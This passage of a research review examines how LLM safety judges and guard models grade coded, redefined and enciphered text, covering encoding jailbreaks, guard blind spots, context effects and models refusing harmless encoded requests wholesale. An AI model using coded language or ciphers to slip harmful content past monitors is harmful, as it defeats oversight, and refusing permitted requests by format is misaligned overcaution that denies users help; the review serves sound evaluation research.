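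Supplying the source's definition raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy on the invented vocabularies from 70% to 97%. When the model wrote its own explanation of each term instead, accuracy reached only 71%, because the explanations fixed 86 errors but introduced 79. Real contracts were harder even with the source's definition. GPT-5.6-terra corrected 163 of its 320 errors on them but got 83 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Contract definitions often refer to other clauses or exhibits, and a codeword defined using another codeword would cause a similar problem.

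A model can also follow a new definition while the word's old meaning still affects its predictions. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, told models that "doctor" means "forest" and then compared the probabilities of "forest" and "hospital" as a word related to "doctor". The control gave the same new meaning to a word with few associations, such as "class". In all 11 small open models, the correct answer had a smaller advantage with the familiar word than with the control. The average reduction ranged from 1.31 to 2.71 in natural-log units, which shrinks the ratio of the two probabilities by a factor of about 4 to 15. The reduction was larger when the old association was stronger, except when the new meaning was the word's opposite. "Forest" could still be much more probable than "hospital", as it was in Wang's worked example, so a test that counts only right answers would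 have missed the effect.

The ordinary meaning's remaining influence could matter when a conversation continues after the definition. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) redefined one word as another across 870 word pairs, then added one more sentence. When told to read "letter" as "mouse", Qwen2.5-14B preferred "letter" to complete a sentence about what the cat chased. Adding an ordinary sentence about a mouse eating crumbs switched its preference back to "mouse". When the added sentence instead used the redefined word in its everyday sense, the definition's effect weakened but did not reverse. Mentioning real soup in a blue-soup conversation could weaken a definition in the same way. The evidence comes from one model, and the task was to choose a word rather than interpret one.

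### Priors about policies

The second step of judging has its own prior, which Alloula and colleagues write as π(*y* | *z*). This prior is how strongly training has tied a kind of content to the label "safe" or "unsafe". To test it, they kept the requests fixed and changed the policy. They use "steerability" to mean the share of verdicts that change as a result.

Removing the policy altogether changed accuracy by at most 0.02, presumably because the base policy resembles the ones developers trained their models on. A judge can therefore agree well with human labels without using the written policy.

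They then tried two altered policies. Under the first, all mentions of self-harm counted as safe and all sexual content counted as unsafe. Under the second, any mention of a sensitive category counted as unsafe, including a request for support resources. On MultilingualPrompts, a judge that followed these policies would have changed over 15% of its verdicts. The judges changed about 5% on average, and their accuracy fell by up to 0.15.

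Alloula and colleagues also ran a control to test whether the judges have trouble with any unusual instructions. Under the control's policy, any mention of a ball sport was unsafe and everything else was safe. The judges graded 240 replies about ball sports, other sports, and topics such as photosynthesis. Most scored above 95%, though Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron Safety Guard did clearly worse. Alloula and colleagues conclude that judges can follow a strange policy as long as it doesn't conflict with what they learned about safety.

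A follow-up shows that a conflict with safety training can't be the whole explanation. The judges applied the ball-sports policy to MultilingualPrompts, where nothing mentions sport, so the correct label was "safe" for every request, including the truly harmful ones. Tiny Aya, Nemotron Safety Guard and the Claude models each got more than 15% of these requests wrong, but most judges gave the correct label, even though their safety training should be strongest on harmful content. An entirely new policy may be easier to follow than a small amendment to a familiar one, which a judge could overlook.

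Renaming the labels also helped. When judges sorted requests into "class 1" and "class 2" under the same rules, with no mention of safety, they made more than twice as many of the required changes on MultilingualPrompts. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with safe and unsafe items weighted equally, so guessing scores 50. Sorry-Bench is a public set of replies to unsafe requests.

| Altered policy | Labels | Multilingual, requests | Multilingual, replies | Novel, requests | Novel, replies | Sorry-Bench, replies |
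|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | safe/unsafe | 57.5 | 68.9 | 62.5 | 66.8 | 80.2 |
| First | class 1/class 2 | 68.1 | 69.3 | 64.3 | 69.0 | 82.7 |
| Second | safe/unsafe | 54.1 | 68.4 | 63.4 | 62.1 | 73.2 |
| Second | class 1/class 2 | 55.9 | 49.4 | 62.9 | 69.4 | 76.9 |

The neutral labels did better in eight of the ten comparisons. One of the two exceptions was slight, but in the other, accuracy on multilingual replies fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, no better than guessing. The neutral prompt also gives a class for each kind of content directly, while the original prompt goes through severity levels, so part of the gain may come from simpler rules. Evaluators who want to use neutral labels should first test them on examples whose correct class is known.

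Other work finds judges more responsive to policy. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave five judges records of AI agents' actions and switched from a strict policy to a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, and only one of the 516 changes went from safe to unsafe. Many verdicts should have changed, because the main sample was chosen to include many cases where strict and lenient human labels differ. Even changes in the right direction may have been in the wrong cases. Moving a policy's exceptions to a separate section at the front, which should not have mattered, also changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond ordinary run-to-run variation. GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest judge tested, showed no change beyond that variation.

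Older models only partly followed the definitions of harm they were given. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) swapped the definitions of "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal" among the three labels. If a model had followed the swapped definitions, its correlation with the original human labels would have been zero or less. GPT-4's correlation fell only from 0.42 to 0.27, so it was still giving the labels much of their usual meaning.

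The policy prior causes few errors on ordinary coded harm, because once a judge understands that "blue soup" means a banned recipe, its training and the policy lead to the same label. Definitions that make alarming text harmless are harder, as when a conversation uses "lemonade" to mean tomato soup. The judge then has to overcome the word's usual meaning, and possibly a trained reaction to the topic, so false alarms are the more likely error.

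### Replies instead of requests

The main sensitivity results concern user requests, but an attack success rate depends on replies. Alloula and colleagues also tested judges on replies, showing each judge a request and a model's answer to it, with or without the annotators' explanation. They report that the explanation consistently helped on NovelPrompts and had no significant effect on MultilingualPrompts. They show the sizes of these effects only in a chart.

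This is the closest existing test of how a definition affects the grading of coded replies, but it is only a loose match. The models that wrote the NovelPrompts replies had also received the explanations, because they often misunderstood the requests without them. They didn't have to keep using the slang, so a reply could restate the request in plain words, leaving the judge with no need for a definition. The judge also always saw the request, so the test doesn't show how well a judge could grade from only the reply and a glossary.

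No study appears to focus on grading the same coded replies with and without the definition that fixes their meaning. Such a study would need replies that stay in code throughout. It would also need harmless replies with the same wording under a different definition, to detect a judge that flags everything.

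## Experiments that show or hide the surrounding conversation

An evaluator who doesn't know about a code can't define it for the grader but can show the grader more of the conversation. Several studies have tested how this affects verdicts by changing only the text around the graded passage. They used ordinary text rather than codes, so the context was often unnecessary and sometimes irrelevant.

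### Hiding the prompt from a guard model

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama Guard 3 on prompts and responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. The guard model labelled each response with its prompt included in one run and without it in the other. It labelled the prompts separately in both runs.

Hiding the prompt reduced false alarms but increased misses. When the prompt was harmful and the response was safe, the guard labeled both harmful in 4% of pairs with the prompt visible and 1% with it hidden. When both were harmful, the guard flagged the prompt but passed the response in 16% of pairs with the prompt visible and 26% with it hidden.

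Tasawong and colleagues call this "shortcut reasoning", meaning that a harmful prompt leads the guard to flag the response without analysing it carefully. That is plausible, but a guard that properly used the prompt to work out what a vague response was about could produce the same figures. Even a crude shortcut would catch some real harm. If a harmful prompt added a fixed amount to the response's score, responses just below the cut-off would cross it. Llama Guard 3 did best in the same study with a cut-off of about 0.1 instead of the usual 0.5, which suggests that many harmful responses score low. An evaluator might therefore recover some of the misses by lowering the cut-off, without showing the guard the prompt.

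The guard did worst on harmful responses to safe prompts, mislabelling over 99% of these pairs, often by calling both parts safe. This category is the closest to a blue soup conversation, since coded requests tend to look safe. The safe prompts don't seem to have caused the errors, though, because they had little effect on how the guard labelled responses. Part of the failure may come from the labelling scheme. Annotators chose between safe and unsafe, and texts without a clear majority were labelled "sensitive". The study counted sensitive prompts as safe but sensitive responses as harmful, so a pair could fall into this category just because the annotators disagreed about it.

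Tasawong and colleagues point out that the harm in their single-turn test is usually evident from the response itself. Their comparison therefore measures the effect of the prompt when the guard can usually judge the response without it. In a coded conversation, the text hidden from the guard would contain the information needed to judge the response.

### Most replies to malicious prompts are safe

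A grader that relies on the prompt will make many mistakes if harmful prompts usually get harmless replies. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, collected 41,944 replies from seven open-weight models to about 6,000 prompts. A judge labelled 1,535 of the replies (3.66%) as harmful. It agreed with each of two human annotators on more than 92% of a sample of 1,050.

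About 53% of the prompts were labeled "malicious". Even if every harmful reply came from those prompts, at least 93% of the replies to them were safe, so a grader that flagged every reply to a malicious prompt would have a precision of at most 7%. The label on the prompt matched the label on the reply in only 50.46% of pairs, which is barely better than chance. Whether a prompt got a harmful reply also depended on the model. Of the prompts, 509 got a harmful reply from at least one of the seven models, but only 18 got one from all seven.

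Only 520 of the 3,178 malicious prompts behind the 93% figure are plainly harmful instructions. The rest are prompt injections, which try to override a model's instructions and may not ask for anything dangerous, so the figure isn't a refusal rate for harmful requests. The models are also fairly small, with at most 27 billion parameters.

These proportions make the prompt look less useful than it did in the Southeast Asian test. If Llama Guard 3 made errors at the rates Tasawong and colleagues found, showing it the malicious prompts behind 1,000 replies, 70 of them harmful, would prevent 7 misses but cause about 28 false alarms.

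Mishra and colleagues also tested classifiers with the reply hidden. They scored each one by the area under its precision-recall curve, which would be 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0.036 here for random guessing. Llama Guard 3, fine-tuned on their data, scored 0.885 with the prompt and reply but 0.052 with the prompt alone. Four other fine-tuned classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.71 with both and 0.38 to 0.51 with the prompt alone. All five had been trained on prompts with replies, so a classifier trained only on prompts might do better without the reply. The experiment shows that a grader needs the reply, but not how much the prompt adds, because no run used the reply alone.

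### Adding documents that should make no difference

Most of a long conversation is irrelevant to any one reply, so a grader that receives all of it has to ignore a lot. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested how well guards ignore irrelevant text. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the user's prompt. The guards were three versions of Llama Guard and two sizes of GPT-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model prompted to act as a guard. Each guard graded 54,179 replies from eight models to harmful queries. It graded every reply twice, once with only the query and once with five passages from English Wikipedia added to the query. The passages were harmless, so a reliable guard would have given the same verdict both times.

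The guards' verdicts on replies flipped in 8.4% of cases on average, with individual guards ranging from 5% to 15%. Their verdicts on queries flipped in 10.9% of cases on average. She et al. checked 150 of the flipped verdicts on replies by hand and found that 64% had gone from right to wrong and 36% from wrong to right. If that sample is typical, the passages reduced accuracy on replies by only about two percentage points. A third of Llama Guard 3's checked flips were for the worse, compared with 80% of Llama Guard 4's, but each of those figures comes from just 30 flips.

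One passage was enough to cause most of the changed verdicts, or flips. GPT-oss-20B, the least stable guard on replies, flipped 12.4% of its verdicts with one passage and 15.5% with eight. The other guards' flip rates rose by at most 1.5 percentage points as the number of passages grew. Relevance had a small effect, with four of the five guards flipping less often when the passages were random. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved documents slightly reduced flips on replies for all five. More reasoning effort cut GPT-oss-120B's flip rate by about 1.5 percentage points.

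When the guards graded queries, the passages tended to shift their verdicts towards "safe". This corrected some false alarms on harmless queries but also led the guards to miss harmful ones. She et al. suggest that guards may associate informational text with safe content. A long, friendly conversation might have a similar effect, although Wikipedia passages are not much like one.

The flip rate is calculated the same way as the context sensitivity that Alloula and colleagues measured with supplied definitions, but here the ideal value is zero. On a blue soup reply that looks safe on its own, a guard with a flip rate of zero would be wrong every time. A coded test needs a grader that changes its verdict because of the definition, but not because of the small talk around it.

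### Adding facts about the user

Context can change a verdict without changing what any word means. Advice to fast may be fine for most people but dangerous for someone with an ulcer. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a judge rate health and financial advice from three models on a 7-point safety scale. The judge rated the same replies with no information about the user and with profiles of users whose vulnerability was low, medium or high.

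The replies scored about 5 (safe) when the judge saw no user profile and about 3 (somewhat unsafe) when the profile described a highly vulnerable user. For users with low vulnerability, the score stayed at 5 or rose to 6, so seeing a profile did not by itself make the judge more cautious. Kempermann and colleagues did not validate these scores against human labels, and they warn that the exact size of the differences depends on their prompt, scale and choice of judge.

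Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, ran a similar comparison on real conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Their judge rated each reply twice, first with only the last five turns of the conversation as context, and then with a profile of health-related facts from the same user's earlier conversations. Depending on the country, 25.2% to 26.3% of the conversations first rated low-risk became high-risk, while only 5.6% to 9.9% of the high-risk ones became low-risk. Fitness advice changed the most, with its high-risk share rising by 26 to 30 percentage points.

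The second grading prompt also asked whether the advice was safe for this user, so the profile may not explain the whole change. The comparison covers 5,657 conversations, all from people who had already revealed something about their health, and risk here means the judge's rating, not observed injury. Still, the first rating already took the recent turns into account. A grader with that much context can lack a fact from a previous session, and it would likewise lack a codeword agreed last week.

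### How context changes human labels

Earlier research on abusive comments had examined the same question with human labellers. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, asked two groups of crowd workers whether 250 comments from Wikipedia discussions were toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people away. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. The groups' labels differed on 13 comments (5.2%). The group that saw the context labelled nine of these toxic and four non-toxic. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since each label came from only three people.

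They then labelled another 20,000 comments, half with context and half without, to train and test classifiers. Giving the classifiers the previous comment did not consistently improve their scores. Google's Perspective, a toxicity classifier that they tested without retraining, scored 79.3 on the comment alone and 81.9 with the previous comment added, a difference that was not statistically significant. On this scale, guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100. Pavlopoulos and colleagues suspected that context-dependent comments were too rare for the classifiers to learn from or to affect the scores much.

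A larger follow-up supports that explanation. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, took 10,000 online comments that people had already labelled alone and had five annotators label each one with the previous comment in view. The toxic-or-not label stayed the same for 94.7% of them. They then ran Perspective with and without the previous comment. Adding it made no visible difference over the whole set, but it clearly reduced Perspective's error on comments where the share of annotators who saw toxicity differed by at least 0.2 between the two sets of labels. The error on those comments remained high, probably because Perspective was trained on labels given without context.

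Context had a larger effect on tweets. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, had crowd workers label 8,018 tweets with the earlier tweets in the thread, and about three months later had the same pool of workers label them without the thread. The workers called 18% of the tweets abusive without the thread and 10% with it. Much of the difference came from swearing, which often turned out to be friendly. The correlation between profanity and the "abusive" label was 0.77 without the thread and 0.39 with it. The share labeled abusive fell by about eight percentage points whether the thread had one earlier tweet or more than five.

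Only some of these changes were improvements. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021) examined the 1,070 tweets whose labels had changed. One of them read each tweet and judged that 55% needed the context. In another 21%, the first label had been wrong regardless of context, and 14% were unclear either way. In the remaining 10%, the first label had been right and the context may have misled the workers. By this count, about 7% of the 8,018 tweets depended on context.

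| Study | Texts | Added context | Labels changed | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 Wikipedia comments | previous comment, title | 5.2% | towards toxic |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 online comments | previous comment | 5.3% | towards harmless |
| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets | earlier tweets in the thread | about 12% | towards harmless |

Classifiers' scores on the tweets with and without context aren't directly comparable, because the two tests used different labels. The best classifier, a fine-tuned version of the language model BERT, had an F1 of 0.893 on single tweets and about 0.76 on tweets with their threads. The single-tweet classifier had to reproduce the labels people gave without context, which it could often do by looking for swear words. The classifier that saw threads had to reproduce the in-context labels, for which swear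 words were a much weaker clue. Testing whether context helps requires scoring both classifiers against the in-context labels, as Pavlopoulos and colleagues did.

These studies predate today's language models, and later results are mixed. *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (Yu, Blanco and Hong, 2022) found that human labels changed for most of the Reddit comments in its dataset when annotators saw the preceding comment. Classifiers also did significantly better when given that comment. The task probably explains much of the difference from the 5% results. Annotators had to separate hate speech from counter speech, which opposes hate, and a rebuttal is hard to recognise without seeing what it responds to.

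*ModelCitizens* (2025) is a set of 6,800 social media posts with 40,000 toxicity labels. Existing tools, including OpenAI's moderation service and its o4-mini model, did poorly on the posts and even worse on versions with added conversational context. A language model wrote that context, so it may not resemble real threads. Even so, neither the 2020 finding that context doesn't improve classifiers nor the opposite claim now holds as a general rule.

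### Whether context is worth the cost

These results suggest an objection to context-aware grading. Extra text takes time and money to process, it causes errors on cases that were easy without it, and the average gain is small. Human workers tended to ignore the context completely when Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed them more than one previous comment. The objection is reasonable for a filter that screens ordinary comments.

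It is much weaker for a coded test, where every item depends on context. Suppose context raises a grader's accuracy by 40 percentage points on texts that depend on it and lowers it by 2 points on all others. If 5% of the texts depend on context, the overall change is

0.05 × 40 − 0.95 × 2 = 0.1 points,

which an experiment would almost certainly fail to detect. If all of them do, the change is 40 points. The 5% is close to the Wikipedia result and the 2 points to the estimate from the retrieved-document study, but the 40 is invented. An average over ordinary comments can't reveal the true figure, because it would look much the same if the gain were 30 points or 50.

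The averages also depend on which labels count as correct. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025), a position paper, argues that context is part of what toxicity is, rather than an extra input that might improve a prediction. That is a strong claim about ordinary insults, many of which are rude in any setting, but it is plainly right for blue soup. If the people who labeled the data never saw the definition, a grader that scores well against their labels has only matched their guesses.

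Even in a coded test, a grader that sees an alarming conversation may also flag harmless replies, such as refusals and recipes for actual soup. An evaluator therefore has to report these false alarms separately from the misses.

Graders can save work by fetching context only when it is likely to matter. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict, from a comment alone, how much the previous comment would change its toxicity score. They used it to pick 250 comments from a pool of about two million, and clearly more of these depended on context than in a random sample of 250. This can work for a reply like "NO!!", which is obviously a response to something. But nothing in a fluent recipe for blue soup suggests that its meaning depends on earlier messages, so with a filter like this it would probably be graded without the conversation.

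## Experiments on enciphered text

Enciphered text usually looks odd at a glance, unlike a fluent recipe for blue soup, so a model can refuse it, and a guard model can flag it, without working out what it means. A test containing only harmful requests can't detect this, because a model that refuses all enciphered text gets the same score as one that refuses only harmful requests.

The encoded text in these experiments can be decoded without earlier context, and in the two main studies the prompt names the rule, so failures come from a lack of skill rather than missing context.

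### The harm gap

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, sent 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. Under the lemonade policy, a matching pair might be a request for a lemonade recipe and a request for the history of lemonade. The main encoding replaced some letters with lookalike characters, and was used with a short template stating that the request was encoded. GPT-5 mini judged whether each reply was a refusal.

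The harm gap is the model's refusal rate on the harmful requests minus its refusal rate on the matched harmless ones:

harm gap = *r*(harmful) − *r*(harmless)

The gap is 1 for a model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless one. It is 0 for any model that refuses both kinds equally often, including one that refuses every request or none.

Llama 3.1 8B refused 99 of the 100 encoded harmful requests, and Qwen2.5 7B refused 91. Both models would look fairly safe on a benchmark with only harmful requests, with Llama slightly ahead. But Llama also refused 99 of the harmless requests, so its harm gap was 0.99 − 0.99 = 0.00. Qwen refused 30 of them, for a gap of 0.91 − 0.30 = 0.61. On the same requests in plain text, the two models had almost the same gap, 0.82 and 0.81.

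The other two models fit the pattern. In plain text, refusal rates on harmful requests ranged from 0.38 to 0.95. Under the encoding they ranged only from 0.91 to 0.99, a spread of 0.08, and four identical models would typically differ by about 0.04 by chance. The spread in refusal rates on harmless requests grew from 0.15 in plain text to 0.69 under the encoding. Under the encoding, the models therefore differ mainly in how they respond to harmless requests, and attack benchmarks rarely collect those replies. Zhang and colleagues read 11 papers on attacks that transform the prompt, and only one reported a false alarm rate for harmless requests transformed the same way.

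A harm gap of zero may be acceptable. Few people have an innocent reason to write in lookalike letters, so a developer might want a model to refuse all such text. Zhang and colleagues take no position on whether it should. But if a model refuses because of the format, its refusal rate is weak evidence of how it would respond to the same request in a format it accepts.

A small gap could also mean that the model understood the harmful requests better than the harmless ones, or understood neither. To check, Zhang and colleagues asked the models to write out the decoded text. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and encoding, the decoding success rates for harmful and harmless requests were within 0.02 of each other. The check mattered most for Mistral 7B, which refused all 200 requests in a second encoding but couldn't decode any of them, so its gap of zero there doesn't show whether it can recognise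 harm.

Llama could decode the second encoding, and its harm gap there was 0.18 instead of 0.00. The gap therefore disappeared completely for only one model with one encoding.

### Separating the template from the encoding

An encoded prompt has different letters from a plain one, and a template introduces it as encoded. Zhang and colleagues added a condition that puts the template around plain text. The table gives refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests and the resulting harm gap. These figures come from a separate run, so they differ slightly from those above.

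| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Tülu 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.93 − 0.10 = 0.83 | 0.93 − 0.11 = 0.82 | 0.96 − 0.16 = 0.80 | 0.37 − 0.01 = 0.36 |
| Template only | 0.99 − 0.83 = 0.16 | 0.92 − 0.12 = 0.80 | 0.98 − 0.46 = 0.52 | 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48 |
| Template and encoding | 0.98 − 0.99 = −0.01 | 0.88 − 0.33 = 0.55 | 0.93 − 0.50 = 0.43 | 0.91 − 0.64 = 0.27 |

Llama lost most of its harm gap under the template alone, with no letters changed. It refused 83 of 100 harmless requests in readable English, apparently because the template described them as encoded. The template barely affected Qwen, whose harm gap fell by 0.25 when the letters were altered. If only plain and encoded prompts had been compared, both models' losses would have been attributed to the encoding.

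Testing only harmful requests can also hide an improvement. The developers of Tülu 3 released the model at three successive stages of training. Between the first and the last, refusals of encoded harmful requests fell from 99 to 94. That drop could be chance (p = 0.06) and, if anything, looks like a decline in safety. But refusals of encoded harmless requests fell from 79 to 48, so the harm gap rose from 0.20 to 0.46. The gap in plain text rose by almost the same amount, from 0.55 to 0.80, so the later training improved the model's handling of encoded requests but left it about as far behind plain text as before.

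The results of a large industry benchmark are hard to interpret for the same reason. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 11 kinds of attack, not all of them encodings. Three of the models gave fewer unsafe replies to the attack prompts than to the original requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may be robust, may have failed to interpret the transformed prompts, or may have refused because of the attack's form, and that the grader may also have affected the results. Testing harmless requests in the same form would show how much of the refusal was a reaction to the form.

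### Two judges that erred in opposite directions

Zhang and colleagues list 12 faults in their own measurements, two of which are in the judges. The first judge labelled each reply as a successful attack or not. Harmless requests in plain text contain no attack, so every reply to them that the judge flagged was a false alarm. It flagged 61% to 70% of these replies, depending on the model.

On the harmful requests, this judge's attack success rate was within one percentage point of the share of replies that weren't refusals for all four models. The harmless plain requests exposed the fault, because the correct grade for them is known in advance. The match alone would not have exposed it, because a model that answers a harmful request often does produce something harmful.

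Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge detects non-refusal. This is slightly too strong, because the judge flagged fewer replies to harmless plain requests than the 84% to 99% that weren't refusals. But the error clearly raises the attack success rate. If a model misreads an encoded request for lemonade and explains how to make tomato soup, a judge like this will probably count the reply as a successful attack. Zhang and colleagues therefore discarded all their attack success rates and reported only refusals.

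The second error made models look safer. A weak model often responds to an encoded prompt by copying the ciphertext back, and the refusal judge counted this as a refusal. Zhang and colleagues had added a clause to a standard grading prompt that told the judge to treat merely repeating the request as a refusal. Copying the text back is unhelpful, but it isn't a decision to decline. The clause raises the reported refusal rate and would lower any attack success rate calculated from refusals.

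To test how ciphertext affected its grading, the judge was given each reply unchanged, then with the ciphertext added, and then the ciphertext alone. It called all 1,500 bare ciphertexts refusals. Adding ciphertext to a real reply changed the refusal rate by at most 0.09, so the judge could mostly handle ciphertext as long as the reply contained something else.

They then recalculated each harm gap without the replies that repeated the ciphertext, and rejected any result that shifted by more than half the width of its 95% confidence interval. The lookalike-letter results passed for all four models, but the results for two other encodings failed for three of the four. In one rejected result, from the final version of Tülu 3, only 59 of the 200 replies did not repeat the ciphertext. The reported harm gap of 0.46 rose to 0.69 when the repetitions were left out, and fell to 0.17 when they all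 counted as refusals and to 0.24 when none did. The rule for handling these replies changed the result more than most differences between models did.

Apart from this, the refusal judge seems reliable. Two language models from other developers checked a sample of 200 verdicts and agreed with 90% to 100% of them in each group, though no human checked this version of the judge.

Six of the 12 faults made safety look better than it was. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is structural, because a broken test tends to show no successful attacks, and researchers have little reason to look for a bug when the result is reassuring.

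### Unread and unenforced failures

A guard model can miss encoded harm because it fails to recover the content (an unread failure) or because it recovers the content and still answers "safe" (an unenforced failure). Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), much of the same team, tried to distinguish the two in *Unread or Unenforced?*. Both failures reduce the guard's block rate on harmful prompts equally, but decoding the text before classification could fix an unread failure, while an unenforced one needs better training on which verdict to give.

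As a guard processes a prompt, it produces lists of numbers called activations, which carry information about the text from one layer of the network to the next. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the activations from plain text. They then applied it to the activations from encoded prompts without further training. If the probe still separates the two kinds of prompt, the guard has probably recovered some of the content. A harmful prompt counts as unenforced if the probe marks it as harmful while the guard labels it safe.

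The experiments tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on the same 200 requests in 19 encodings. A probe can succeed for the wrong reasons, so the experiments included a series of controls. The table gives the number of encodings left after each control.

| Control | Error it rules out | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the harmful and harmless labels | The probe succeeds by chance | 17 | 12 |
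| Shuffle labels only among prompts of similar length | The probe reads length | 6 | 7 |
| Require a higher score than on encodings the guard's base model can't decode | The probe reads surface patterns | 4 | 4 |
| Test on requests that are new to the probe | The probe recognises the request | 3 | 4 |
| Compare with harmless plain text in the same template | The guard blocks regardless of content | 3 | 3 |

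The length control made the biggest difference. The harmful requests averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, and every encoding preserves some of that gap. With only the first control, the study would have reported that the guards read most of the encodings and let much of the harm through.

The controls also removed the most striking result, in which Llama Guard 3 appeared to decode 77 of the 100 harmful prompts in one cipher and blocked none of them. Its base model, the general language model it was built from, couldn't decode that cipher at all, so the probe had most likely picked up a surface pattern.

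The last control dealt with WildGuard's tendency to block harmless text. For one encoding, WildGuard blocked 44 of 100 harmless plain requests in the template but only 25 of 100 encoded harmful ones. It still blocked 45 of the harmless requests without the template. The 25 blocks are therefore poor evidence that it detected harm, and Zhang and colleagues withdrew an apparent 56 unenforced failures per 100.

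Three encodings were left for each guard. One only reorders words and serves as a comparison. Of the other two, only text interleaved with invisible characters gave results clearly above zero. Over 200 random splits of the requests, Llama Guard 3 averaged about 8 unenforced failures per 100 harmful prompts and WildGuard about 7. Most splits fell between 2 and 16 for Llama Guard 3 and between 2 and 14 for WildGuard. Before the test on new requests, the figures had been 17 for Llama Guard 3 and 23 for WildGuard.

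WildGuard's count of harmful prompts that it read but failed to flag could be due to chance. The probe counts a prompt as read if it scores higher than three quarters of the harmless prompts, so a quarter of the harmless prompts also count as read. On this encoding, Llama Guard 3 missed 17 of 100 harmful prompts and WildGuard missed 29. If the probe also counts a quarter of unread harmful prompts as read, chance would produce about 4 apparent failures of this kind for Llama Guard 3 and 7 for WildGuard. Llama Guard 3's actual count is twice its chance figure, but WildGuard's is no higher than its own. However, testing on new requests weakens the probe, so Zhang and colleagues treat both counts as lower bounds.

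Even a real unenforced failure, as the study defines it, shows only that the content is present in the activations, not that the guard could have used it for the verdict. Zhang and colleagues propose erasing the signal the probe detects to see whether the verdict changes, but they haven't done this.

On the true ciphers, neither guard blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful prompts. The base models couldn't decode most of the ciphers, but Zhang and colleagues call the guards' failures "unmeasured" rather than concluding that the guards didn't read the text, because a simple probe at one point in the network may miss content that is there. An earlier version of their software had recorded such cases as "not decoded", even though the measurement was missing.

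They also looked for guards that block encoded text without reading it, as Llama 3.1 8B seemed to do when it refused nearly everything in the template. They found at most 1 case per 100 on the encodings that passed the controls, but that count used a lenient threshold and included the test requests in the probe's training data. A stricter version gave 7 to 26 cases. The template's effect on block rates is better evidence. It reduced the gap between Llama Guard 3's block rates on harmful and harmless text by at most 0.12, whereas a very similar template reduced the corresponding gap for Llama 3.1 8B, the guard's base model, by 0.67.

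### A separate label for confused replies

A model that fails to decode a request may produce gibberish or misread the request and answer a different question. Such a reply is neither a refusal nor harmful, but a grader with only those two labels must assign one.

Suppose a model receives 100 encoded requests for lemonade recipes. It refuses 40, gives a lemonade recipe for 10, and misreads the other 50, answering about something else. Counting every non-refusal as a success gives an attack success rate of 60%. Counting only lemonade recipes gives 10%, which is correct but makes the model look more cautious than it was, because 50 of the 90 replies without a recipe came from misreading the request. A model that was equally willing to give recipes but better at decoding might give far more. Reporting all three counts separates refusals from misreadings.

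The grading guide in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) tells graders that a long unreadable string is probably a failed attempt at base64 and deserves a heavy penalty, though they can try decoding it first. The penalty keeps the reply from counting as a success, but a low score doesn't show whether the model was confused or just vague.

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, used a judge that labelled each reply as harmful, partial, refusal or confused. Their simpler rule-based grader had counted many confused replies as successes. The success rate still depended heavily on whether partial replies counted. On encoded and otherwise disguised prompts, the judge labelled 62.3% of replies harmful or partial, but only 7.1% harmful. It received only the first 500 characters of each reply, and nobody has properly validated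 it against human labels. In a preliminary check, a non-expert found much less harm than the judge did.

In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight graders label the same 100 replies from Qwen2.5 7B to encoded harmful requests. Each grader received the plain request, the encoded prompt and the reply. Each counted between 0 and 8 replies as compliant, so they agreed that the model had delivered little harm. But the number of replies each didn't count as refusals ranged from 49 to 100. The same replies could therefore support an attack success rate of 0% or 100%, depending on the grader and the definition of success.

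The graders had a "gibberish" label, but it covered only incoherent text. No label fit a coherent answer to a misread request, and the reference grader called 94 of the 100 replies "evasive", as if the model had dodged the question. Bin Safi's guidelines for human annotators separate these cases with two labels. "Nonsense" includes sincere answers to a misread request, and "sidestepped" covers replies in which the model understood the request but answered something else. In two sets of about 40 replies to various kinds of attack, pairs of annotators agreed on which of six labels to use 85% and 79% of the time, so people can apply the scheme fairly consistently.

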